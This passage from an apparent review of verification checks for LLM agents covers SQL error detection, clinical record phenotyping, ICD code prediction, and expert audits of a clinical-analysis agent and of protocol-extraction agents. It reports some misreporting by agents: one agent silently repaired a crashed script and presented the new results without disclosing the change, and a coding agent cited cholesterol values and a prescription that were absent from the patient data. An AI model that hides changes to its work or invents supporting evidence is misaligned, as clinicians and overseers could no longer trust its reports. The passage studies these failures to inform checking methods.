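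Research on SQL described this limit long before LLM agents existed. Brass and Goldberg (2005), in *Semantic Errors in SQL Queries*, separated errors that a program can detect without knowing the task from errors that take knowledge of the task to detect. A query for employees whose job is both clerk and manager always returns nothing, so it is wrong whatever the task was. In the student exams they analysed, 18 per cent of solutions contained an error of the first kind and 10 per cent contained one of the second.

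LLMs rarely write queries that fail to run. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 667 wrong queries that one model had written for BIRD and found that 658 were valid SQL with the wrong meaning. For example, a user asks for students who have no friends, and the query returns those who have some. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports that, with recent models, self-correction repaired nearly all execution errors other than timeouts, but not queries that ran and confused similarly named columns.

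A model that reads the question can catch more of these errors, but it also raises false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,018 queries, about half of them wrong. GPT-4o identified 85.3 per cent of the wrong queries but also rejected 31.5 per cent of the correct ones. At the same rates, if only 15.5 per cent of the queries were wrong, as in the UniProt study, about two-thirds of the queries it rejected would be correct.

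Rules can also check the query against the question. *PV-SQL* (2026) describes a system that searches the question for phrases with a definite meaning in SQL. If the question asks for "different" items, for instance, the query must remove duplicates. Such a rule can catch a change of meaning that an ontology cannot, but only when the question contains a phrase that somebody anticipated.

The curated check caught a smaller share of the wrong answers when the agent was given the curated ontology before writing the query than when it was given the data-derived one. The difference was 14.3 percentage points, with an interval from 9.3 to 19.9. An agent that has followed the curated ontology has probably already avoided some of the errors the check would catch.

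### Other questions and other graphs

The generated questions were easy for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6 per cent of them correctly, but only 11.8 per cent of 170 human-written questions about UniProt. On the UniProt questions, the curated ontology flagged 34.3 per cent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 11.7 per cent of its correct ones. These flags were 8.7 points more precise than random, with an interval from 1.9 to 15.5. The check may be more useful on realistic questions than the main results suggest, but on human-written questions about Rhea, the flags on Sonnet's answers were no better than random.

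Exact-match scoring may explain part of the low accuracy, because people often don't specify which columns they want and an answer with an extra column counts as wrong. For the generated questions, the researchers ran plausible alternative readings and rejected or reworded any question whose answer depended on the reading.

Scoring also depends on the reference queries. An independent agent reproduced the correct answer for all 30 questions sampled from an earlier version of the generated set, so that set is unlikely to contain many faulty references. Faulty references are a bigger concern in SQL research. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates from a human audit that the reference query was probably the worse reading of the question in 17.5 per cent of 508 cases.

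The registered claims cover only UniProt, but the curated ontologies did no better on the other graphs. For the six models with enough correct answers, the curated ontologies' false-alarm rates ranged from 20.5 to 25.9 per cent on a corporate graph, from 23.2 to 63.0 per cent on Rhea, and from 56.3 to 72.8 per cent on a private graph of nearly a billion statements. On that private graph, the data-derived ontology flagged almost no correct answers.

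Most of the private graph's data used names that differed from those in its ontology, so an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms. The false-alarm rates then rose to between 69.7 and 85.1 per cent. Nobody outside the project can reproduce this result, because the graph is not public.

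## Measuring what format retries add to the reading of clinical records

The PhenoAgent system searches hospital records for patients who match a clinical query. It retries an answer only if the format is wrong, whereas the check tested in the database study tried to judge content. In 2026, PhenoAgent's developers measured what the retries contribute by scoring the same run with and without them.

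Each query combines two findings, such as cardiac arrest and ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model turns the query into two true/false fields, then reads the notes from one hospital stay and fills in both fields, giving a reason for each value. Six models did this separately, all running on local computers.

When a reply failed schema validation, PhenoAgent asked the same model again, up to two more times. The first reminder told the model to reply in JSON with exactly two items, and the second added a template to copy. Neither reminder mentioned the patient. A well-formed reply that wrongly reported ECMO would not trigger a retry.

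Physicians' labels were the reference standard for 842 hospital stays in Tohoku and 196 in Okayama, both in Japan. Each model had to answer twelve queries per stay, for a total of 10,104 in Tohoku and 2,352 in Okayama.

### Scoring the run without its retries

The developers recorded which attempt first produced a valid answer for each pair. They then calculated what the score would have been if every failed attempt had counted as "no match". This keeps all the other answers the same, so random variation between runs cannot affect the comparison, as it could if the system were run again with retries switched off.

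The score is macro F1, the mean of the queries' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. A rescued pair is one where a retry produced a valid answer.

| Model | Tohoku: pairs retried | Rescued | Change in F1 | Okayama: pairs retried | Rescued | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.91% | 98.8% | +0.5 | 11.61% | 98.2% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 7.43% | 83.8% | +1.5 | 5.95% | 77.1% | 0.0 |
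| DeepSeek-32B | 0.04% | 100% | +0.2 | 0.13% | 100% | −0.2 |
| MedLLM-72B | 0.01% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.13% | 0% | 0.0 |
| CALM3-22B | 0% | – | 0.0 | 0% | – | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B | 0% | – | 0.0 | 0% | – | 0.0 |

The retry loop fixed format errors very well. GPT-OSS-20B's first answer was invalid for about 1,300 Tohoku pairs, and after retries only about 16 of them still had no valid answer. But the model's F1 rose by only half a point in Tohoku and fell by one point in Okayama.

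Format compliance was also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B failed validation most often but had the highest mean F1 of the six models in Tohoku, 67.3. CALM3-22B never failed validation and had the lowest, 41.2. CALM3-22B's published specificities imply about 310 false positives in Tohoku, all of which passed validation on the first attempt.

### Why so many rescues changed so little

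The counterfactual counts a failed answer as negative, so a rescue changes the score only if the new answer is positive. The fall in Okayama must therefore come from rescued answers that were false positives. In the smallest case, DeepSeek-32B needed only three retries and its F1 fell by 0.2, so at least one of the three rescued answers was wrong. A single false positive on the query for sepsis with acute kidney injury would be enough to cause that fall.

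True matches were also rare. The published proportions imply that roughly 140 of the 10,104 Tohoku pairs, or 1.4 per cent, were true matches. If format failures occurred at random, about 18 of the 1,300 pairs that GPT-OSS-20B had to retry were true matches, and "no match" was already the right answer for the rest. In that case, retries could have raised the share of correct answers by at most 0.2 percentage points.

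When positives are rare, a weak system can look accurate. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* reports on an LLM that labelled signs and symptoms in the notes of 93,674 patients. Measured against a physician's review, the model was 99.3 per cent accurate, but it found only 69.7 per cent of the true signs and symptoms, and only 68.4 per cent of those it flagged were right, for an F1 of about 69. In Tohoku, a program that answered "no match" to everything would have been 98.6 per cent accurate.

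F1 does not count correct negatives, so rarity alone does not explain the small gains. GPT-OSS-20B flagged about 187 Tohoku pairs, of which about 112 were right. If the rescued answers had been a random sample of its output, removing them would have reduced both numbers by about 13 per cent and lowered F1 by roughly 4 points, but the measured difference was 0.5 points. The same estimate for DeepSeek-70B is about 2 points, fairly close to the measured 1.5.

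GPT-OSS-20B may have produced malformed replies mostly for stays that did not match the query, or its rescued positives may have been wrong more often than its other positives. The published totals don't show which of these happened, or whether the malformed replies contained the right values. If many did, a more tolerant parser could have recovered those values without a retry.

### How far the small changes can be trusted

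Some queries have so few matches that one answer can outweigh the changes in the table. For sepsis with disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC, widespread clotting in small blood vessels), two stays match under the most favourable reading of the Tohoku labels. PhenoAgent flagged both and one other stay, for an F1 of 80. If a format failure had made it miss one of the two matches, the F1 would have been 50, and the mean over twelve queries would have dropped by 2.5 points.

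The Okayama F1 scores are even more fragile. They cover only seven of the twelve queries, presumably because no stay matched the other five. The retry rates cover all twelve, so some of the rescued answers could not affect F1. One of the seven queries, pelvic fracture treated by interventional radiology (treatment guided by imaging, often through a blood vessel), has a single match. One false positive on that query would lower its F1 from 100 to 67 and the mean by 4.8 points.

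The developers give no confidence intervals for the changes in F1. A gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1.0 are both compatible with retries having no consistent effect on accuracy.

The result also depends on which labels the answers are scored against. With the hospital's routinely recorded labels, GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.6 points from retries in Tohoku and DeepSeek-70B gained nothing, whereas DeepSeek-70B had gained more than GPT-OSS-20B with the physicians' labels. The answers were identical in both comparisons, so the reversal comes entirely from the labels.

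Retries can be worth having even with no gain in F1. Without them, someone would have to decide how to handle about 1,300 missing answers from one model. Treating a missing answer as negative is acceptable only because so few patients match. If half the patients matched, that default would be wrong half the time.

### Three models or six

PhenoAgent counts a patient as a match only if every model in its ensemble agrees. Its developers describe the ensemble as six models in one place and three in another. They tried all 63 possible combinations of models on the Tohoku data, chose a set of three and applied it unchanged to Okayama.

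The accuracy figures confirm that the scored system cannot have used all six models, because a unanimous vote finds only the patients that every member found. For pelvic fracture with interventional radiology, PhenoAgent found 72.6 per cent of the Tohoku matches, while DeepSeek-70B found 40.9 per cent and MedLLM-72B 63.5 per cent, so neither of those two models can have been a member. The results for heart attack with ECMO rule out CALM3-22B in the same way, which leaves GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-32B and Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B.

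Retries raised the ensemble's F1 by 1.3 points in Tohoku and lowered it by 0.6 points in Okayama. If those figures describe the three-model version, nearly all of the effect came from GPT-OSS-20B, because the other two models together had only about four format failures in Tohoku and three in Okayama. The ensemble could gain more than GPT-OSS-20B did alone because the other models can overrule false positives in the outputs it recovered through retries. But the developers present the figures as results for six models, so this explanation is uncertain.

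### Wrong answers in the right format

PhenoAgent scored lowest in Tohoku on its two sepsis queries, but the evidence from them differs in strength.

For sepsis with acute kidney injury, its F1 was 43.2 in Tohoku and 41.3 in Okayama. In Tohoku it flagged 22 stays, about 10 of them correctly, and missed about 14 others. The 12 or so false positives were all well-formed answers, because a reply must pass validation to count as positive. Most of the misses were probably well formed too, since GPT-OSS-20B had only about 16 pairs without a valid answer across all twelve queries and the other two members had almost none. More format retries could therefore have improved the results for this query very little.

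The labels for this query were less certain, and its Tohoku F1 ranged from 29.3 to 55.3 depending on how the developers sampled the physicians' judgements. A note usually mentions ECMO by name, but a reader may have to infer sepsis or kidney injury from laboratory values and the course of an illness, which could make the query harder for both models and physicians.

For sepsis with DIC, the F1 was 34.3, with an interval from 0 to 80. PhenoAgent flagged three stays, of which zero to two were correct, depending on the physicians' labels. The low score is therefore weak evidence of domain errors.

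A clearer case comes from Okayama, where two stays matched the query for cardiac arrest with hypoxic encephalopathy (brain damage from lack of oxygen). GPT-OSS-20B found both, but Llama-3.1-Swallow-70B returned a correctly formatted "no match" for each, so the vote, which had to be unanimous, missed them too. Largely because of this query, PhenoAgent's mean F1 in Okayama was 71.1, compared with 79.9 for GPT-OSS-20B alone. In Tohoku, where the developers had chosen the ensemble, voting had raised the mean from 67.3 to 71.6. In both places, PhenoAgent still agreed better than any single model with the labels that two physicians agreed on, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

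None of this measures what a check with clinical knowledge would add. To find out, the developers would need to build one, such as a rule that compares kidney function values in the record with a definition of acute kidney injury. They could then score runs with and without it, as they did for the format retries, but they would also have to count corrupted answers.

### Codes that exist but mean something else

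The same gap is easier to see with diagnosis codes, because anyone can look up each code's official meaning. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts which ICD codes a hospital will record at a patient's next stay. A program looks up every proposed code in the ICD dictionary and discards any that does not exist.

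For one patient in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, the agent's second round of research added eight codes. All eight existed, but the agent had misunderstood at least three of them.

| Code | The agent's description | Official meaning | Recorded at the next stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R73.9 | abnormal liver enzymes | hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar) | yes |
| G62.0 | alcoholic neuropathy | drug-induced polyneuropathy | no |
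| D73.89 | anaemia | other diseases of the spleen | no |

Two of these are near misses. Abnormal enzyme levels belong to the next category, R74, and alcoholic polyneuropathy is the next code, G62.1. A validator that only checks whether a code exists can catch an error that produces an unused code, but not one that produces the code for a neighbouring diagnosis.

The hospital recorded R73.9 at the next stay, so the evaluation counted the prediction as correct. An abnormal liver test gives no particular reason to expect a code for high blood sugar, so the agent was right by accident. Wang and colleagues found this error by reading the saved explanation, since comparing the predictions with the recorded codes would not have revealed it.

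The validation step can also hide such a mismatch. After finding a code in the dictionary, the program replaces the agent's term with the official title. A reader who sees only "hyperglycaemia" beside R73.9 in the cleaned-up list has no reason to suspect that the agent meant something else. Similarly, in the earlier biopsy example, deleting "mm" made a wrong value acceptable.

As a second safeguard, another model was supposed to judge whether the code, the patient's history and the medical evidence all referred to the same condition, but all three codes got through. For some MIMIC-IV decisions, the system used an older reply format that did not record this judgement separately, so it is unclear whether the judging model missed the mismatches or never assessed them.

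### How common the mismatches are

Wang and colleagues give no overall rate. In one case they examined in full, GPT-5 predicted 20 codes without the dictionary titles and misdescribed four. It described B95.61, a code for a staphylococcus infection, as one for *E. coli*, and O34.13, a benign tumour of the womb during pregnancy, as a scar from earlier surgery. O34.13 again counted as a correct prediction. They chose the case as an illustration, so its error rate of one in five is probably not typical.

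A broader comparison suggests a lower rate among correct predictions. It covered 441 codes from an older database that both systems had predicted correctly. GPT-5 graded how well each explanation matched its code on a scale from 0 to 5, and explanations written with the official titles scored 0.07 points higher on average. If every mismatch lowered the score by five points, that difference would mean between one and two extra mismatches per 100 codes. The comparison left out wrong predictions, where misunderstandings may be more common.

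In the case with 20 codes, all 20 new explanations matched their codes once the model had the official titles. This made the list easier to inspect but no more accurate, because the model wrote the explanations after the system had finalized its predictions. Both systems had predicted only three of the 20 codes correctly.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's description with the official title before accepting a code. The retry loop could then return a specific failure message, such as "G62.0 means drug-induced polyneuropathy, but the description is alcoholic neuropathy". The dictionary supplies the missing knowledge, so the model would only have to choose the code that fits its description. The check would still have to match different wordings of the same diagnosis to avoid false alarms.

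A matching title does not show that the patient has the condition. For another MIMIC-IV patient, the agent proposed E78.5, the code for raised blood fats, and described it correctly. It justified the code with an LDL cholesterol of 162 and a prescription for atorvastatin, and cited real articles about long-term treatment. The patient's input contained no cholesterol values or medications. The agent added nine codes in that round, several based on similarly invented evidence, and the hospital recorded none of the nine at the next stay.

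To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose that the agent quote the exact passage or identify the recorded event it used for each code, so that a program can look it up. The lookup would catch an invented cholesterol value but not a genuine passage that fails to support the diagnosis. Some coding agents therefore have a separate step to review the clinical support for each code.

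## Expert audits of clinical work that ran without error

Deciding whether a diagnosis code fits a patient takes medical knowledge, and deciding whether a statistical model fits a clinical question takes statistical knowledge as well. In an expert audit, specialists make these judgements after the agent has finished. The errors they find remained after the agent's own checks. Because the agent may never have noticed them, an audit does not usually show that it tried and failed to fix them. Two audits from September and October 2026 cover agents that analyse clinical data and agents that turn trial documents into structured data.

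### An eye-clinic study, analysed again

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It covers 7,802 eyes treated with injections for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The original study, *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020), came with its analysis code, so the five auditors could compare Claude's work with a finished analysis. Three of them had worked on the original study.

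Survival analysis measures the time until an event, and it can include cases whose follow-up ended before the event happened. A hazard ratio compares the event's rate at two values of a variable, so a ratio of 1.43 per five letters of starting vision means that eyes starting five letters higher on the chart had a 43 per cent higher rate of the event. The main event here was reaching 70 letters, roughly 20/40 vision. The other two outcomes were how long an eye stayed at that level and how long it took to fall to 35 letters or fewer.

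The agent worked in three modes. In Chat it could not run scripts by itself, in Code it wrote and ran them on a local computer, and in Cowork it also chose the programming language and the strategy. It did each of three tasks three times in each mode, in separate sessions, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it was given the definitions of the three outcomes, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it was given a plan that the investigators had drafted from the original paper. Eighteen runs therefore included an analysis.

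The table shows the analysis of time to 70 letters. Five runs reported the hazard ratio as 1.075 per letter, which is correct but unusual, and the table shows it converted to 1.44 per five letters.

| Task and mode | Eyes analysed in each run | Hazard ratio for starting vision in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Own plan, Chat | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | none (crash); 1.44; 1.44 |
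| Own plan, Code | 5,794; 5,794; 5,794 | 1.44; 1.44; 1.44 |
| Own plan, Cowork | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Given plan, Chat | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.260; 1.219; about 1.430 |
| Given plan, Code | 5,978; 5,978; 5,978 | 1.264; 1.436; about 1.430 |
| Given plan, Cowork | 5,978; 5,809; no output | 1.433; 1.261; no output |

### The same 184 eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan dropped 184 eyes each, as did one Cowork run. Wu and colleagues trace the loss in the Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality in the code, such as "more than" rather than "at least", which excludes cases exactly on the boundary. The 184 eyes probably belong to 184 patients, because the dataset, published as *Insights from survival analyses during 12 years of anti-VEGF therapy* (2020), contains only first-treated eyes, and Fu and colleagues give its total of 7,802 as a number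 of patients.

The sessions were independent, so no run could have copied the mistake from another. The model apparently tends to write this condition the strict way, and resampling cannot remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. A developer who ran the analysis nine times and took the most common cohort size would have chosen 5,794, which seven of the nine runs produced. Comparing modes would have exposed a disagreement, because two Cowork runs got 5,978, but somebody would still have had to work out which number was right.

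The problem was not visible in the headline results either. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years across the completed runs, whichever cohort they used, compared with the published 2.0. The hazard ratio of 1.44 matched the original, and five of the runs with the smaller cohort also matched the original's concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks the eyes. The missing eyes made up 3.1 per cent of the cohort, and losing them had little visible effect here. In another dataset, the cases on the boundary might differ more from the rest, so losing them could distort the results even though the code ran without error.

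When the auditors questioned the model in separate sessions without any files, it gave the correct, published cohort size of 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly after a web search. But in the analysis sessions, the agent's summaries reported whatever its own scripts had printed.

When the investigators' plan stated more explicitly who was eligible, seven of the eight completed runs analysed the correct cohort of 5,978 eyes. Wu and colleagues write that all eight did, but they also list 5,809 eyes for one Cowork run.

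Agreement between runs can also mislead in estimates of medians, which Wu and colleagues suggest may be dependable because the runs agreed so closely. The runs agreed on a median of 0.54 years for the time an eye stayed at 70 letters or better, but the abstract published with the dataset gives 1.1 years. The two figures may define the start or end of that period differently. If they don't, every completed run was wrong by about a factor of two.

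### A variable that the plan ruled out

In their plan, the investigators told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model, the regression that estimates the hazard ratios, and explained why. All eight completed runs with that plan included the variable anyway. Injections accumulate during follow-up, and doctors give them partly according to how the eye is doing, so the variable can absorb some of the effect of starting vision. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision dropped to between 1.22 and 1.26. In the other four it stayed close to the original, presumably because their scripts handled the variable differently.

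One Cowork run departed from its own plan in the same way. The plan, the most detailed of the nine the agent wrote, explicitly excluded injection count, but the script included it and produced a hazard ratio of 1.329. The run with the least specific plan had the right cohort and a ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to say whether better plans go with worse code, but a reviewer clearly cannot rely on the plan to know what the code does. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce stated patterns more reliably than deliberate omissions. They did not test this, but it fits these runs.

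The evidence that the code departed from the plan is firmer than the evidence that including injection number was a statistical mistake. The abstract published with the dataset reports a hazard ratio of 1.123 for injection number, so at least one of the original models contained the variable. A note in the audit even describes it as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time.

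A short script could have caught this departure without a statistician's help. It would compare the variables in the model's formula with those the plan allows and return any difference to the agent as a failure message. The plan already contained the information needed for this check.

### One run that crashed and one that did not

The first Chat run planned to treat vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but its script entered vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent fixed the problem, reran the analysis, and reported the new results in its summary without mentioning the crash or the change. The original script could not have produced the reported numbers.

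Wu and colleagues list 5,794 eyes for this run, so the repair apparently did not change the cohort. Only the crash, not the missing eyes, had produced an error message.

The second Cowork run with the investigators' plan produced wrong results without crashing. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, one per row, so that variables such as injection count can change over time. The original analysis has 35,949 rows. This run used Python instead of R, split the intervals too finely and produced 83,088 rows. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of eyes that the model ranks in the order they reached the event, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

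Judged by concordance, the faulty analysis looked like the best model. A loop that retried whenever concordance was low would have accepted this run and might have rejected the correct ones. Only someone who knew roughly how many rows to expect could have spotted the error from the row count.

The same run reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent came close to detecting an error when it called this result paradoxical, but it then interpreted the result as a finding and left the contradiction unresolved. An eye specialist would more likely have suspected the code, because the association runs in the wrong direction.

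The numbers in the summaries matched the execution logs in nearly all runs, so a check comparing the two would have passed almost all of them, even though the agent had copied wrong numbers along with right ones. A clinician rated the 17 longer narrative summaries and found eight satisfactory on every criterion. The audit's run-by-run results show that seven of those eight described an analysis that had either lost the 184 eyes or used the excluded variable.

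Clinical review of the text caught some errors. One summary claimed that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach 70 letters, but the original study had found no difference between drugs. That run's hazard ratio for starting vision nearly matched the original study's, so checking that number alone would not have revealed the false claim.

### Tests that the agent ran only on request

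A Cox model assumes proportional hazards, meaning each hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. None of the 18 analysis runs tested this assumption. One mentioned it in its written plan but contained no code to test it. None of the runs checked for multicollinearity, which arises when two variables overlap so much that the model cannot separate their effects.

Wu and colleagues later prompted the agent to run such diagnostics, and it did in 17 of 18 runs. They report this figure for the multicollinearity check in their results section and for the proportional-hazards test in their discussion, so it is unclear which they counted. Either way, the agent could write and run the test and had only needed to be told to. Adding standard diagnostics to a prompt takes little effort and helps with the problems somebody thought to list, but neither of these tests would have found the missing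 eyes.

The diagnostics also revealed flaws in the original analysis. Several variables, including starting vision, violated the proportional-hazards assumption, so the reference value of 1.434 averages over an effect that changes with time. The original code also did not account for correlation between data from the same patient, though this is probably a minor omission if each patient contributed only one eye, as the counts suggest.

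Because of these flaws, a match with the original is limited evidence that an analysis is correct. An agent that had tested the assumption unprompted and fitted a better model would have reported a different hazard ratio, and the comparison would have flagged it as a deviation. The auditors read the code line by line when a run's numbers differed from the reference, so they could also have missed errors that didn't change the numbers.

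A researcher with six years of experience in clinical data analysis examined the runs, and the person who had performed the original analysis confirmed the findings. The reported errors are therefore probably real departures from the original analysis, though an outside statistician might have judged some choices differently.

The sample is small, with one model, one dataset and three repetitions of each condition. The three Code runs that wrote their own plan came out nearly identical, so the second and third add little beyond showing consistency. The 184 missing eyes are best understood as one model repeating the same error seven times. They are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in other studies. The dataset had also been cleaned by hand before publication, and raw hospital records would give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

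### Nine agents and 150 trial protocols

The second audit has the opposite design, with each agent run only once on each of many documents. A clinical trial protocol sets out who may join a trial, what the trial measures and what happens at every visit. For *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) collected 150 public protocols with a median length of 122 pages and asked agents to convert them into structured data. They tested nine models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the loop. The agents could search the document, run code, look at images of the pages and revise their work before submitting a file.

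The agents almost always produced a usable file. A missing, empty or unreadable file accounted for at most 3.6 per cent of the failing runs in any task. On visit schedules, the agents encountered an average of 2.2 tool errors per run and worked past them. Nearly all the remaining failures were errors in the content.

| Task | Protocols | Best agent | Weakest agent | Leading cause among failing runs |
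|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | 134 | 87.8% | 67.1% | inaccurate transcription (88.0%) |
| Disease under study | 40 | 85.0% | 67.5% | wrong domain concept (51.7%) |
| Table of visits and activities | 37 | 86.8% | 32.5% | wrong table structure (58.9%) |
| Study timeline | 3 | 23.2% | 0% | wrong domain concept (65.2%) |

The scores are F1, except for the timeline score, which is the share of planned visits that the agent recovered with the right attributes. On a fifth task, the best agent reached an F1 of 67.4 per cent for the trial's endpoints (the measurements that decide whether it succeeded), and 58.7 per cent when each endpoint also had to be linked to the right objective.

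The percentages in the last column show how the causes divide among failing runs, not how often runs fail. Lin and colleagues count a run as failing if it contains at least one defect. A protocol has about 30 eligibility criteria on average, so an F1 of 87.8 per cent means roughly three or four mismatches per protocol. By this definition, even the best agent probably failed on most protocols.

### Transcription errors that change who can join

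Some of those mismatches are harmless, such as a dropped comma, which counts as an error because the scoring ignores only capital letters, spacing and final punctuation. Lin and colleagues also found mismatches that change the meaning. Among transcriptions that were otherwise nearly exact, 167 had a changed comparison sign and 308 had a changed number. In one, "≥ 100 meters" became "> 100 meters", which would exclude a patient who can walk exactly 100 metres. The output is still well formed, as it was when the same slip dropped the 184 eyes from the eye-clinic analysis.

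If the two counts cover all nine agents, which together had to transcribe nearly 36,000 criteria, the agents changed a sign or number in about 1.3 per cent of criteria. That is about four such changes for every ten protocols, in text that software may later use to select patients.

Damaged files explain part of the difficulty. In 40 of the 134 protocols for this task, the PDF's text layer lacked the eligibility section or contained garbled characters, so the agent had to read the section from an image of the page. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 per cent on the intact files and 84.6 per cent on the damaged ones, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.1 and 43.8 per cent. An agent that copies from a garbled text layer may produce well-formed lines with wrong characters, and no tool reports an error.

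### Errors of structure and of concept

In visit tables, one misread merged cell can shift every later mark on the page to the wrong visit. The table still looks complete, with the right activities, visits and number of marks. Most of the other failing runs on this task (37.5 per cent) missed pages that contained a table.

Finding the right pages did not generally separate good agents from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 opened 96.0 per cent of the pages that held visit tables but scored 54.7 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra opened 84.8 per cent and scored 86.8 per cent. Longer runs did not guarantee better results either. Claude Sonnet 5 took 69 turns per run and scored 74.7 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra took 16 turns to reach its higher score.

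Conceptual errors look even more convincing. One protocol studied recurrent embolic stroke, in which a clot travels to the brain, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation", a heart rhythm disorder that can cause such clots. To reject this answer, a check would have to distinguish the condition the trial treats or prevents from others the document mentions.

The timeline task required output that followed the Unified Study Definitions Model (USDM), a standard with its own fixed vocabulary for describing studies. A visit counted as recovered only if its type and its mode of contact, such as in person or by telephone, matched the reference. Three Claude Opus models recovered none of the 69 visits, even though they had opened nearly all the relevant pages. Lin and colleagues report that agents often identified the right visits but described them with the wrong categories.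 One misunderstood convention can make every visit in a protocol count as missed, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the agent misread all 69 visits. The task also covered only three protocols.

### Who did the judging

Experts made the reference answers for this audit, except for most of the timeline data, which came from official examples of the standard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the answers for each protocol, and one of five specialists checked every field against the PDF and corrected the draft. The lead annotator then reviewed the result. Starting from a draft saves time, but a specialist is more likely to overlook a plausible mistake in a draft than to make the same mistake from scratch. Any remaining mistakes would favour agents that make the same ones, perhaps especially other Claude models.

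The classification of causes is weaker evidence than the scores because Claude Opus 5, one of the nine agents under test, detected the defects by comparing each output with the reference. Opus 5 also decided which visits and activities corresponded in the timeline task, but the F1 scores for the other tasks come from fixed matching rules.

Each agent processed each protocol only once, so the audit cannot show whether an agent would repeat a particular error. The eye-clinic audit can show this, but only for one model on one dataset. Neither audit recorded whether the agent had reconsidered a wrong value before submitting it, so their error counts cannot be used to estimate how often a retry fails.

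### A second reading with the protocol open

Lin and colleagues tested review and repair separately. Their system, TrialScribe, is built around Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a hospital's or company's own computers. Its first part is a set of written instructions, called skills, that explain how protocols present the information and which conventions the output must follow. The second is a verification loop, in which the same model, in a new session, compares the draft with the protocol and lists errors with page numbers and corrections. A program checks that this report is complete and consistent, and the agent makes the corrections it can support from the source. The audit then repeats, for at most two rounds.

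Scoring the draft and the final version of the same runs isolates what the loop contributed.

| Output | Draft F1 | F1 after audit and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | 72.2% | 82.3% |
| Objectives | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| Endpoints | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Disease under study | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The gain was largest where transcription caused most failures. An auditor that has both the criterion and the page can find a missing phrase or a changed number by comparing them, without any medical judgement. For the disease under study, reading the page again did not help on balance, probably because the draft already used words from the protocol but had chosen the wrong ones. With 40 protocols, however, a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Lin and colleagues also report only the total scores before and after, so readers cannot tell whether the audit made any correct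 answers wrong.

This result is more favourable than those of most experiments on intrinsic self-correction, and the different conditions help. The auditor works from the source document, does not see the conversation that led to the draft, and has to name specific errors. Qwen3.8-27B also made more errors than the leading models, which left more to correct. Lin and colleagues did not test the loop on a stronger model.

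The skills and the loop were tested separately and together on 40 of the eligibility protocols. The plain agent scored 65.4 per cent. Adding only the skills raised this to 68.0, adding only the loop raised it to 73.1, and adding both raised it to 79.9. The loop added 7.7 points without the skills and 11.9 with them, so the auditor seems to have been more useful when it had access to the conventions. Each figure comes from a single run per protocol, and differences of a few points could be chance.

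On the timeline task, Qwen3.8-27B with TrialScribe recovered 65.2 per cent of the visits, up from 5.8 per cent and well ahead of every frontier model without it. The skill tells the agent which conventions to follow, including giving clinical visits the type "Visit" and putting words such as "unscheduled" in another field. Lin and colleagues do not separate the effect of the skill from that of the loop on this task. Still, the plain agents had often found the right visits but given them the wrong categories, so the instructions probably account for much of the gain.

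For visit tables, the agent checks its own work during the same session. One of its tools checks the table's structure, such as whether every row fills the grid, but it reads only the agent's output, so it passes a table whose marks have all shifted one visit to the right. The skill's instructions therefore also require the agent to compare each column heading with an image of the page, and they forbid changing a heading unless something on the page contradicts it. If an unnecessary correction drops one footnote marker from a heading that spans 15 columns, all 15 columns fail to match, and a few such corrections can cancel all of the loop's gains.

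## Trials of checks that use clinical knowledge

TrialScribe's auditor could compare a draft with the protocol and a set of written conventions. Other clinical systems give their checks different material, such as the values of related variables, rules that experts wrote in advance, or the official meaning of a code. The errors a check can catch depend on what information it has that the first attempt lacked, and some of these systems add very little.

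### Comparing variables with one another

Many clinical variables constrain each other. For example, if tumour reaches the margin (the cut edge of a specimen), the distance from the tumour to the closest margin cannot be 0.3 cm. *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2026) describes a retry loop that checks such relations. The main test used 217 colorectal cancer cases from a Texas medical centre. The agent read the gross description, a pathologist's account of how the removed tissue looks to the naked eye, and filled in eight categorical variables and four measurements.

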